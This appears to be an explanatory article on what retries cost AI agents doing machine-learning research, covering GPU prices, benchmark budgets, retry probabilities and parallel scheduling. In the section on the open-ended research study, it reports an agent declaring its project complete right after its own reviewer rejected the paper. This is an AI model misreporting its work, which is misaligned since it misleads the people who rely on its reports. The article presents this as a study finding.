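# The Compute and Wall-Clock Cost of Retrying Experiments in Automated Machine-Learning Research

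## What is a retry in machine-learning research, and what does it cost?

Machine-learning research is mostly experimental because theory rarely shows in advance whether a change to a model, its data or its training procedure will help. To find out, researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. In the last few years they have begun to hand this work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs, read the output and choose the next step on their own.

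An agent can correct a faulty line of code in seconds, but testing whether the corrected program trains a better model takes longer, often hours. The training run occupies one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most models train, throughout that time. A GPU suited to this work rents for several dollars an hour. An agent with a fixed budget or a deadline can therefore make only a limited number of failed attempts, and that number depends largely on how much money or time each attempt takes.

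An *attempt* is one execution of an experiment, from launch to a result or a crash. A *retry* is another attempt at the same step of a project after the agent has noticed a failure. An agent that mistakes a failed attempt for a good one does not retry and carries the wrong result into the next step. The *detection probability* is the chance that the agent recognises a failed attempt as failed, and it varies greatly between kinds of failure.

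### The research loop

A research agent proposes an idea, writes and runs the code for it, reads the result, and revises the idea or the code. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026), a benchmark of how well agents use their GPUs, has tasks built around this routine, and one of them makes a good running example.

The agent has to decide which of nine new optimizers to adopt for training a small language model. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its internal weights. The agent may adopt a candidate only if training takes at most 25% longer than with a baseline optimizer and the loss after 1,000 training steps is at least 0.005 lower. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The available files allow 50 training runs, five for each optimizer including the baseline, and each run takes one GPU for between 68 and 142 minutes.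 Pakhomov and colleagues replayed recorded runs to the agents on a simulated GPU, so the durations and losses come from real training.

Agents do a lot of this kind of work. The nanoGPT speedrun is a community contest to train a small model of 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run agents on a track of the contest that fixes the model and the data and leaves only the optimizer and related settings open. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 language models.

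A *harness* is the software around the language model that gives it tools, memory, budgets and rules for running jobs. Each training run has a *seed*, the number that fixes the run's randomness, such as the model's starting weights. Repeating a run with new seeds measures how much of the result is due to chance. A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which a run can resume. A *pilot run* is a smaller version of an experiment, with less data, fewer steps or a smaller model, that comes before the full one. *Early stopping* ends a run before its planned end because the partial results already answer the question. *Unneeded work* is GPU time used by runs that the answer did not depend on.

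### Four ways to fail

A **crash** is the easiest failure to notice because the program stops and prints an error message, usually with the line at fault. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on an automatic checker for models in the programming library PyTorch, included in its tests 28 reported bugs with code that reproduces them. Thirteen raised an error visible without any tool, nine were silent, and six turned out to be questions rather than bugs. A crash happens only when the program reaches the faulty line. Arrays of the wrong shape stop a run at its first training step, while a wrong folder name in the code that saves the finished model stops it at the end, perhaps eight hours in. Both errors take a trivial edit to fix, but the late crash adds another eight hours unless the run left a checkpoint.

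A **silent bug** lets a program finish and report a plausible but wrong number. The nine silent bugs in *torchtest2* include code that shuffles inputs and labels independently, so that they no longer match, and an accuracy score computed on arrays whose shapes do not correspond. Professional code has silent bugs too. *TTrace* (2025), which presents an error checker for training spread over many GPUs, reproduced 11 from the public issue pages of two libraries for training large models and found three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. In some of these bugs, an operation received an outdated or wrongly scaled input, and training continued but produced a worse model.

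To catch a silent bug, an agent has to compare its result with something it already trusts, such as a published baseline loss or a small calculation whose answer it can work out separately. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that a check that reliably catches every silent bug is infeasible, because the correct output depends on the operation, the data and the context of the call. Inspecting the model before training could not catch six of the nine silent bugs in *torchtest2*, or 15 of 18 silent training errors from another collection, because they were in the training loop, the data pipeline or the framework around the model. Both samples are small and include only bugs that people eventually found.

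It is hard to say when a silent bug will be noticed. Someone who knows how fast the loss should fall can spot mismatched labels in the first minutes of training. A bug in the accuracy calculation can't be noticed until the evaluation runs, and then only if somebody doubts the score.

A third possibility is **noise**, where the code is right but the result is too uncertain to interpret. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so a new optimizer that beats the baseline by 0.005 in one run apiece may have done so by chance. Only repeated runs can show whether it did. If the loss of a single run varies with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If σ is 0.005, the agent needs eight runs of each optimizer, or 16 in total, for a gap of 0.005 to be two standard errors from zero. For a gap half as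 large, it needs 64 runs in total.

Contest organisers have had to write rules to guard against noise. According to Prime Intellect's account of the speedrun, results must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", which means trying seeds until one gives a good result. The rules in *record submissions*, for another contest in training small models, require an improvement of at least 0.005 and evidence at p < 0.01, meaning that luck alone would produce so large a gain less than one time in a hundred. Entrants typically need several independent runs to show that. Noise is thus a late failure almost by definition, because it becomes visible only after a run has finished, and often only after several have.

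Finally, **the idea may not work**. The code is right and the measurement is clear, but the new optimizer is no better than the old one. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three Yale students describe dozens of failed experiments, mostly with optimizers, activation functions and training schedules, before one change took 0.6 seconds off the speedrun record. Comparison with the baseline reveals some bad ideas sooner than others, depending on what is wrong with them. In a smaller optimizer task from Pakhomov and colleagues, one of five candidates broke the speed limit six minutes into its first run. The other four had to train to the end on three seeds each before their average losses could be compared.

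A bad idea and a silent bug can look the same in the log, since both produce a disappointing result. An agent should fix a bug and retry the experiment, but drop a bad idea. If it confuses the two, it either abandons a good idea or wastes GPU time on a bad one.

### Three costs that come apart

Each attempt uses tokens, GPU-hours and wall-clock time. The *token cost* is what providers charge for the text the language model reads and writes, priced per token (a word or part of a word). A *GPU-hour* is one GPU held for one hour, whether busy or idle. *Wall-clock time* is elapsed real time.

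The usual yardstick for GPU-hours is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists it at $4.50 an hour on demand in late 2026; the price was $3.85 before 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Prices vary with the seller and the type of rental. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the faster SXM version at $4.39 and the PCIe version at $2.89, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved H100 in its US regions at $5.19 in August. Pakhomov and colleagues used $6.88. Market prices were lower earlier, with the composite in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* staying between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026.

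To repair a crash, the agent reads perhaps 20,000 tokens of code and error messages and writes 2,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At those rates the repair costs $0.30 + $0.15 = $0.45, the same as six minutes on an H100 at Nebius' price. The GPU time therefore costs about as much as the tokens if the rerun takes five minutes, and 80 times as much if it takes eight hours.

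Tokens can still cost more than GPU time. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch, gives each attempt 12 hours on an A10, an older and cheaper GPU. Hugging Face estimates that an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model uses $400 of tokens per paper, while 12 hours of GPU time cost $18 at its assumed rate of $1.50 an hour. In one run of the nine-optimizer task, by contrast, tokens cost about $2 and GPU time $520. The balance depends largely on how long the experiments run relative to the amount of code the agent writes.

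Running experiments in parallel on several GPUs shortens wall-clock time but does not reduce GPU-hours. The 50 optimizer runs add up to 70.6 GPU-hours, which would take almost three days on one GPU and at least 17.7 hours on four. Fifty GPUs could finish in 2 hours and 22 minutes, the length of the longest run, because the agent can launch all 50 runs at once. A retry cannot run in parallel with the run it corrects, since the agent has to see the first run fail before launching the corrected one. Extra GPUs therefore help an agent test more candidates or seeds, but do much less to speed up a chain of failures and repairs.

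The cost of a retry also depends on how the GPUs are rented. Runpod bills by the second, so a crash after 20 seconds costs about two cents on one H100. AWS charges up front for a reserved block, and the reserved time keeps running while the agent debugs. With 32 H100s at $4.50 an hour each, ten minutes of debugging cost 32 × $4.50 ÷ 6 = $24 in idle GPUs, plus 45 cents for tokens. Paying more does not always shorten the wait, either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, and time spent looking for a machine also counts as wall-clock time.

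### A price ladder

The table prices attempts of different sizes at $4.50 per H100-hour. For another rental price the last column scales in proportion.

| Work | GPUs × time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test (checks one piece of code) | 1 × 10 seconds | 0.003 | about $0.01 |
| Five-minute training run | 1 × 5 minutes | 0.083 | $0.38 |
| One run of the nine-optimizer task, on average | 1 × 85 minutes | 1.41 | $6.35 |
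| Eight-hour run | 1 × 8 hours | 8 | $36 |
| Two-day run on four 8-GPU machines | 32 × 48 hours | 1,536 | $6,912 |

Real projects exist at most of these levels. The guide *karpathy/autoresearch* describes a small system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits the training code, trains for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improved or reverts it otherwise. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, caps each task at eight hours on one to six H100s, or $36 to $216. The two-day reservation is AWS's pricing example, which cost $6,041 in March 2025 before the operating-system fee and would cost $7,973 at August 2026 rates.

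A single experiment can also consist of many modest runs. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets from scientific simulations, on which researchers test models that learn physics. Hugging Face calculates that evaluating one new model design on it takes 960 GPU-hours, from five learning rates (optimizer step sizes) × 16 datasets × 12 hours on one H100. That costs about $2,400 at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour, or $4,320 at $4.50. A crash in one of the 80 runs wastes at most 12 GPU-hours, or $54 at the higher rate. A silent bug in their shared code wastes the whole $4,320 if nobody spots it before the final table. Repeating everything on three seeds would triple the cost even if nothing failed.

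Engineering can lower the cost of an attempt. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that in early 2024, training the speedrun's model to its target loss took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s, which is 6 GPU-hours, or $27 at today's Nebius price. Contestants later cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds, or $1.40, and the Yale students' record of 81.2 seconds costs $0.81, so the money for one attempt in early 2024 would now pay for 33. This reduction took a community of contestants more than two years on one fixed training target, and an agent with a new question usually starts without comparable prior work.

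## How many attempts fit in the money and time an agent is given?

Money and time each limit how many attempts an agent can make. An agent with B dollars that pays c dollars per attempt, including tokens, can afford B/c attempts. Suppose it also has T hours and spends s hours writing code before the first run, t hours on each run, and d hours between runs reading the output and editing. It has time for about (T − s)/(t + d) attempts on one GPU. The agent can make at most the smaller of these two numbers, rounded down.

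The eight-hour run costs $36, so an agent with $100 and 24 hours can pay for two and runs out of money before it runs out of time. With $500 it could pay for 13, but only three fit in a day, or two if the agent spends any time writing code. More money would allow more runs only if it paid for a second GPU.

### Three benchmarks

Benchmarks fix the money and time in advance, so attempts are easy to count. MLE-bench is a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. PaperBench, whose token bill came up earlier, asks agents to reproduce papers. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a third benchmark, built from five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. It removes each paper's new method from the code, leaves in the older methods that the new one beat, and asks the agent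 to invent something better.

The table gives the limits for one session, meaning an agent's whole stint at one task.

| Benchmark | GPU | Time limit | Token budget | Attempts per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | one, 24 GB of memory | 24 hours | none listed | about 1–20 on heavy tasks |
| PaperBench | one, 24 GB of memory | 12 hours | about $466 | at most 12 one-hour runs |
| ResearchGym | one A100 | 12 hours (24 for some agents) | $10 ($20 for some agents) | 8.4 on the main sub-task |

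The MLE-bench count comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research agent built at Meta. They estimate that on heavy tasks, an agent that has one GPU and waits for each run to finish gets through between one and 20 candidate solutions a day. The AIRA2 agent stops any run after nine hours, and only two runs of that length fit back to back in a day. The table's PaperBench figure is an upper limit that assumes all 12 hours are spent on one-hour runs. An agent that has to write a paper's whole codebase first will complete far fewer.

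ResearchGym's 8.4 is an average over 15 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the number varied widely by task. The agent made 4.3 attempts at the main sub-task on a reinforcement-learning task and 12.7 on a task about splitting scientific text into tokens. It took 99 minutes on average to reach its first attempt, but 252 minutes, more than a third of the 12 hours, on a task about explaining predictions from time series. On an image-and-text retrieval task, the main sub-task alone used $9.66 of the $10, for fewer than six attempts. Under the same limits, time was therefore the scarcer resource on one task and money on another.

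Only one of the 15 sessions beat the strongest baseline on its main sub-task. Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the best session on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries and on experiments similar to ones it had already run.

### Five-minute experiments

Karpathy's autoresearch, by contrast, uses training runs of only five minutes, not counting startup, and the agent keeps running experiments for as long as its owner leaves it on. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Those changes also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

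The reported numbers don't quite fit together. Seven hundred five-minute runs take about 58 hours, and only 576 fit in 48 hours, even with no pauses between runs. Kahn describes a single agent following a single path, so something else must explain the total, such as a second GPU, many runs that crashed early, or a loose use of "two days". The order of magnitude is still plausible, and it is far above anything in the table.

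Cheap attempts matter a great deal here because only 20 of the 700 experiments, or one in 35, produced an improvement. All 700 runs together cost about $260 of H100 time at Nebius' price, and the same money buys seven eight-hour runs. If each of those also had a one-in-35 chance of finding an improvement, there would be an 82% chance that all seven failed. The comparison is rough, since a researcher would choose seven long experiments more carefully than 700 short ones. Some of the 20 improvements may also be luck, because the agent keeps any change that lowers the loss, and over hundreds of comparisons a few changes will look better by chance. The 11% gain on a second model is good evidence that they were not all luck.

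Other users have reported smaller numbers. According to Kahn, Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left the system on overnight and got 37 experiments and a 19% gain on a model for company data. Another user, writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly, reported 40 experiments from an overnight run. The agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. At five minutes each, 40 runs add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes of training, while an eight-hour night has room for 96 runs. More than half the night presumably went to startup and the agent's own reading and writing, which is the d in the formula above.

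Some of those 40 experiments also tested the wrong thing. A linter, a program that tidies code automatically, on the rented machine changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent checked its own record of edits, where the value was still 0.5, and kept proposing ideas. Nothing crashed and the scores looked plausible. The user noticed only because experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, and estimated that about four hours of compute were lost. This was a silent bug of the kind described earlier, and it affected more experiments because the loop was fast.

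### Setup and repair at LinkedIn

Few companies publish how long their agents take between attempts. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives timings from LinkedIn, where agents have been rebuilding models for jobs such as ranking and recommendation in PyTorch since May 2026. The old models use TensorFlow, another neural network library, or XGBoost, which makes predictions with decision trees.

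The agent first writes a PyTorch version and tests it on one GPU with a sample of the data. One test trains the model for 30 steps to see whether the loss falls. For models that come from TensorFlow, another test compares the new model's predictions with the original's on the same inputs. If a test fails, the agent gets the scores and error messages, repairs the code and tries again. Full training on many GPUs starts only after an engineer approves the result.

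Setup plus the first scored iteration took 2.5 hours at the median and 15 hours at the 90th percentile. Later repair iterations took 46 minutes and 3.2 hours, respectively. A retry therefore takes less than a third as long as the first try, because the environment, the data loading and most of the code already exist. With a 24-hour limit, a project at the median pace would have time for 28 repairs after its first iteration. One at the 90th percentile on both measures would have time for two.

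Most projects needed far fewer than 28 iterations. The median was four, the 90th percentile was ten, and the maximum was 17. This stage took 6.3 hours at the median and 32 hours at the 90th percentile. The 46 minutes include the agent's work as well as the GPU's. Thirty training steps on sampled data are quick, so a faster GPU would probably shorten a repair only a little. A successful full training job took a median of 33 minutes, so full training was not the slow part either. Of 115 projects, 92 produced a fully trained model, and 77 of those passed the quality checks. The median time from start to exported model, including engineer review, was 2.4 days.

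### Running out of money, or of time

The clearest evidence that an agent can run out of either money or time first comes from a study with generous budgets. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work. One question was about controlling the "personas" of language models, and the other was about how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable on new data. Each agent had $3,000 for tokens, separate credit for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension granted near the original deadline.

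Spread evenly, $3,000 over 144 hours is about $21 an hour. An agent that spends faster runs out of money first, and a slower one runs out of time. The two main runs, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both spent more slowly than that. The agent on the persona question used just over a third of its token budget, and the one on the tabular question used about 40%, or roughly $9 an hour, and handed in its final draft with two hours left. At one point an agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

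The team then repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, around $60 an hour, and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate solution only after most of the money was gone. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper and used them up on a couple of drafts.

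Both kinds of agent could have made more attempts than they did. The Opus agents could check their money, GPU credit and remaining time at any moment, and according to the logs they often did. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent tried and dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the project defending a negative result. During the extra day, the persona agent launched one of the few big late experiments, a nine-hour test of a new method on three GPUs, which failed.

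Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a bigger budget would have changed the outcome. The human reviewers gave the two Opus papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and mainly criticized the choice of experiments and data. The sample is small, with two research questions and three main runs, and the original papers' experiments used far more GPU time than the agents did. But the spending figures come from logs, so they don't depend on the reviewers' judgment. An experiment budget only sets an upper limit on attempts, and these agents fell well short of theirs in opposite ways.

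### One after another, or all at once

An agent that can afford several attempts also has to decide when to launch them. Suppose a training run takes eight hours on one GPU and succeeds half the time, and the agent can pay for three runs. If it launches them one after another and stops at the first success, it needs the second run half the time and the third a quarter of the time. It therefore makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts on average, which take 14 hours and 14 GPU-hours. If it launches all three at once on three GPUs, it finishes in eight hours and uses 24 GPU-hours. Either way, the probability that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

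This calculation leaves out that an agent making serial attempts can learn from each failure before trying again. If reading the first failed run raises the second attempt's chance of success to 70%, and reading the second raises the third's to 80%, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The chance of success rises to 97%, and the average cost falls slightly because the agent needs a third attempt less often. Parallel attempts at 50% each would need five GPUs and 40 GPU-hours to reach 97%. The agent can also combine the two, for example with two runs at once followed by one informed retry.

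| Plan | Chance of success | Average time | Average GPU-hours | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in series, odds stay at 50% | 87.5% | 14 hours | 14 | $63 |
| Three in parallel | 87.5% | 8 hours | 24 | $108 |
| Two in parallel, then one retry at 70% | 92.5% | 10 hours | 18 | $81 |
| Three in series, odds rise to 70% and 80% | 97% | 13.2 hours | 13.2 | $59 |

Under a deadline, the serial plan is worse than its averages suggest. It can take up to 24 hours, and PaperBench's 12-hour limit allows only one eight-hour attempt, so the agent succeeds half the time. With three GPUs, it could run three attempts in parallel and would succeed 87.5% of the time within the same limit, but the benchmark provides one GPU.

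Parallel attempts may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a bug in the shared code ruins all three runs, and that without the bug each run succeeds 71% of the time. Each attempt still has about a 50% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%, compared with 87.5% if the attempts were independent. Serial retries would do no better if the agent didn't investigate the failures. An agent that investigates the first failure may find the bug before starting the second run.

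The evidence is mixed on how much diagnosis raises the odds of success. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a case where it clearly helped, in a Kaggle competition on predicting magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. Their agent added a second prediction task to a model that was already doing well, and the score got worse. The next agent read the logs and saw that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the loss was still falling. It concluded that the idea was sound but the training was too short, trained a larger model for longer, and reached a bronze-medal score. Later versions reached gold.

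The LinkedIn iteration counts that Ray and colleagues measured are almost exactly what a constant one-in-five chance of passing the checks on each iteration would produce: a median of four iterations per project and a 90th percentile of 11. That chance is well below the 70% and 80% in the table, and the counts give no sign that later repairs are more likely to work than earlier ones. However, easy projects may pass early and leave the hard ones behind, which would hide any improvement in the agent's odds on a given project.

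### Parallel tools in practice

Two groups let agents run experiments in parallel and got opposite results. Garikaparthi and colleagues added a tool that let their agent launch several training jobs and check on them later. With the tool, the agent's average score fell from 39% of the level in the original papers to 13%, and the share of sub-tasks it finished fell from 26.5% to 11.2%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the agent with the tool appears to have been run for one session per task, while the standard agent was run for three.

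According to the logs, the agent launched three jobs on the reinforcement-learning task, found their log files empty when it checked, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes because it assumed they had failed. On the retrieval task, it saw an error message, kept polling for another 22 messages without investigating, and then hit the same error again. The agent also had only one GPU, so running jobs in parallel could save time only when a single job left part of the GPU unused.

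AIRA2 gives each of eight agents its own GPU and uses a separate program to schedule their work. The program keeps a pool of candidate solutions with their scores. As soon as an agent finishes, the program picks a candidate for it to improve, favouring high scorers. About 15% of the time, it picks two candidates for the agent to combine. No agent has to wait for another or monitor more than its own experiment. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions against two simpler arrangements: a single GPU, and eight GPUs whose agents started from scratch each time and shared nothing. The scores below are average percentile ranks among the human entrants, with standard errors of about 3.5 points.

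| Arrangement | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight GPUs, shared pool | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight GPUs that share no results reach a good result sooner than one GPU, then level off at about the performance that one GPU reaches by the third day. By then the eight have used 576 GPU-hours and the single GPU has used 72. Independent attempts mainly save time in this experiment, as in the calculation above. The shared pool lets an agent build on what the others have found, which is closer to a serial chain of informed retries running eight at a time.

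At equal GPU-hours the advantage of the shared pool is smaller. Eight GPUs for three hours scored 3.1 points more than one GPU for 24 hours, a difference within the noise, and the gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Four GPUs did as well as eight from 24 hours onwards. From runs with one to eight agents, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula in which the score grows with log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1), where N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and γ and β are constants. For a fixed number of GPU-hours C = N × t, the product is largest when γt = βN, so the best number of agents is √(γC/β). With their constants, the best use of 24 GPU-hours is four agents for six hours, and doubling the GPU-hours multiplies the best number of agents by about 1.4. They claim this only for their own system.

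LinkedIn's system for improving finished models works in rounds. It typically launches four experiments at once, waits for the slowest, and then picks the best as the starting point for the next round. Waiting means that all four experiments compete against the same model. Because agents release GPUs they aren't using, the wait mainly adds time rather than GPU use. A search takes 48 to 72 hours, and Ray and colleagues report that the system improved 28 of 100 production models on data held back for the final test.

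The value of extra attempts also depends on how well the agent can tell good ones from bad ones. In the main AIRA2 runs, a separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden data. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let the agents choose their own test data and report their own scores, the system reached the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. The extra 48 hours on eight GPUs used 384 GPU-hours without measurable progress. Some candidates appeared to be improvements only because of lucky test splits, and in some cases a bug in the scoring code produced a perfect score that no correctly scored candidate could beat.

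## How does the price of an attempt change the odds of finishing a project?

A project usually needs several steps to succeed in a row. An agent that tests a new optimizer has to load the data correctly, write the optimizer and the evaluation, and train the model, and a mistake in any of these can spoil the final number. In the simplest model, a project has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, so the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ. Four steps at p = 0.7 give 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and twenty steps at p = 0.9 give 0.12.

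These figures allow one attempt per step, and retries improve them.

### The retry formula

Suppose an attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the agent notices with probability d and tries again, up to k attempts in total. If the agent doesn't notice, the project fails. An attempt therefore ends in a detected failure with probability x = (1 − p)d.

The agent reaches the second attempt only after a detected failure, which has probability x. It reaches the third after two detected failures, with probability x², and attempt number j with probability x^(j−1). Each attempt that it reaches succeeds with probability p. Adding up all k attempts gives

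P(success) = p(1 + x + x² + … + x^(k−1)) = p(1 − x^k)/(1 − x).

Each term of the sum in the first bracket is the probability that the agent makes that attempt, so the sum, (1 − x^k)/(1 − x), is the expected number of attempts. The chance of success is p times that number. With perfect detection, x equals 1 − p, and the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The price of an attempt affects the odds by setting k, the number of attempts the budget covers. As in the previous section, k is B/c rounded down, but here B is the step's budget and c is the cost of an attempt, both in GPU-hours. The table is for a hard step with p = 0.3 and a budget of 12 GPU-hours, which is $54 at Nebius' price.

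| GPU-hours per attempt | Attempts | Success, d = 1 | Success, d = 0.8 | Success, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | above 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an agent detects all of its failures and has a fixed compute budget, its chance of finishing the project falls from near certainty to 0.30 as each attempt takes more compute. The chance falls in steps because the budget covers only a whole number of attempts. At 4.1 GPU-hours per attempt, the budget no longer covers a third attempt, and the chance of success drops from 0.66 to 0.51. Reducing an attempt from 1 GPU-hour to 0.1 adds only about one percentage point. An agent that misses half of its failures gains little from reducing attempts below 4 GPU-hours, because it usually accepts a bad result before it gets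 a good one.

The agent doesn't always use its whole budget of 12 GPU-hours. When each attempt takes 4 GPU-hours, it makes 2.19 attempts on average and uses 8.8 GPU-hours. When each attempt takes 0.1 GPU-hours, it makes 3.3 attempts and uses a third of a GPU-hour.

Assuming perfect detection and a one-in-five chance of success per iteration, which fits the LinkedIn projects, 49% of projects would finish within three iterations and 89% within ten. The median repair took 46 minutes. If every repair had needed an eight-hour training run instead, ten repairs would have taken more than three days.

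Detecting a small improvement can also increase the compute needed per attempt. The agent trying to detect an improvement of 0.005 despite the noise needed 16 training runs. At 1.41 GPU-hours per run, one trustworthy attempt takes about 23 GPU-hours, so 100 GPU-hours are enough for four attempts, compared with 70 if each attempt were a single run.

### A project with one expensive step

Code steps usually cost much less to retry than training runs. Suppose a project has three code steps and one training step, all at p = 0.7, with perfect detection and free code retries. The agent repeats each code step until it works, so the project succeeds exactly when the training step does. Free code retries alone raise the chance of success from 0.24 to 0.70. A second eight-hour training run, at $36, raises it to 0.91, and a third raises it to 0.97.

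If the agent detects only 80% of its failures, x is 0.24, and even unlimited attempts raise a step's chance of success to only 0.7/0.76 = 0.92. This limits the four-step project's chance of success to 0.92⁴ = 0.72. With unlimited code retries, the project's chance is 0.55 with one training attempt, 0.68 with two and 0.71 with three, so the third attempt now adds three percentage points. If the agent detected 90% of its failures, the limit would be 0.85.

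Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* In their model, a step can fail because the agent rejects all R attempts it is allowed, or because it accepts a wrong result. If ρ is the chance that the agent rejects an attempt and α is the share of accepted results that are wrong, a step succeeds with probability at least (1 − ρ^R)(1 − α). This matches the formula above when ρ = x and R = k. More retries reduce ρ^R but do not change α.

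They also derive how accurate the checking must be. A chain of N steps can reach a success probability of 1 − δ with a finite number of retries only if α, the share of accepted results that are wrong, is below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For four steps and a 90% target, at most 2.6% of accepted results may be wrong, which at p = 0.7 means that the agent has to detect about 94% of its failures. For 20 steps it has to detect about 99%. These are worst-case figures for an agent that never repairs a mistake it has accepted. An agent that later corrects old errors can manage with less accurate checking.

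In the same model, an agent is more likely to finish the project if it keeps the steps that already passed. If it restarts all four steps after each failure, at least one of three complete attempts succeeds 56% of the time. If it keeps accepted steps and allows three attempts at each, it finishes 90% of the time. An agent may reserve many more attempts than it uses. In a hypothetical case from Liu and colleagues, a chain of 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each reserves 1,200 attempts, but an agent that rejects half of its attempts makes fewer than 200 on average.

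### Where to spend the next GPU-hour

The project's success probability is a product over steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Researchers can therefore compare ways of using GPU time by their gain in log success probability per GPU-hour and choose the one with the largest ratio. If each attempt at a step fails with probability x, adding an attempt to the k already planned gains ln[(1 − x^(k+1))/(1 − x^k)].

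The next table does this for p = 0.7 and perfect detection, where a code attempt takes 0.1 GPU-hours and a training attempt takes 4.

| Attempt added | Step success | Gain in log success | Gain per GPU-hour, code | Gain per GPU-hour, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.70 → 0.91 | 0.262 | 2.62 | 0.066 |
| Third | 0.91 → 0.973 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 0.017 |
| Fourth | 0.973 → 0.992 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
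| Fifth | 0.992 → 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.057 | 0.001 |

The agent should allow every code step a fourth attempt before it reserves GPU time for a second training run, and a fifth only after that. In a 12 GPU-hour budget, allowing two attempts at every step reserves 8.6 GPU-hours and gives each step a 0.91 chance of success, so the chance of finishing the project is 0.91⁴ = 0.69. Allowing two more attempts at each code step reserves another 0.6 GPU-hours and raises the chance of finishing to 0.89.

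The rule works because each further attempt at a step gains less than the one before. It can go wrong when an attempt needs more compute than is left. Here 2.8 GPU-hours remain, too few for a third training run, so the agent can only use them for something smaller.

A better check can raise the odds of success more per GPU-hour than another training attempt. Suppose half a GPU-hour of extra testing raises the detection rate d from 0.8 to 0.9 for one code step with unlimited retries. The step's success rate rises from 0.92 to 0.96, a gain of 0.08 in log success per GPU-hour. A third training attempt at d = 0.8 gains 0.011 per GPU-hour, about a seventh as much. Pilot runs can also raise detection with little compute, and a later section derives their cost formula.

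Some agent systems already consider cost when they credit an improvement. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) presents a method for agents that search for better programs. The method gives two equal improvements different credit if one cost more to obtain, and adjusts the credit to the remaining budget.

### When failures repeat

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability p of success. But a step often fails because it is hard or because the agent misunderstands it, and then the next attempt fails for the same reason.

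Suppose half of all steps have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. With perfect detection, three independent attempts succeed 99.9% of the time on the easy steps and 27.1% on the hard ones, an average of 63.5%. The simple formula, applied to the average p of 0.5, gives 87.5%. The agent would need up to 14 attempts per step to exceed that rate. With eight-hour runs, that means a budget of $504 per step, compared with $108 for three attempts.

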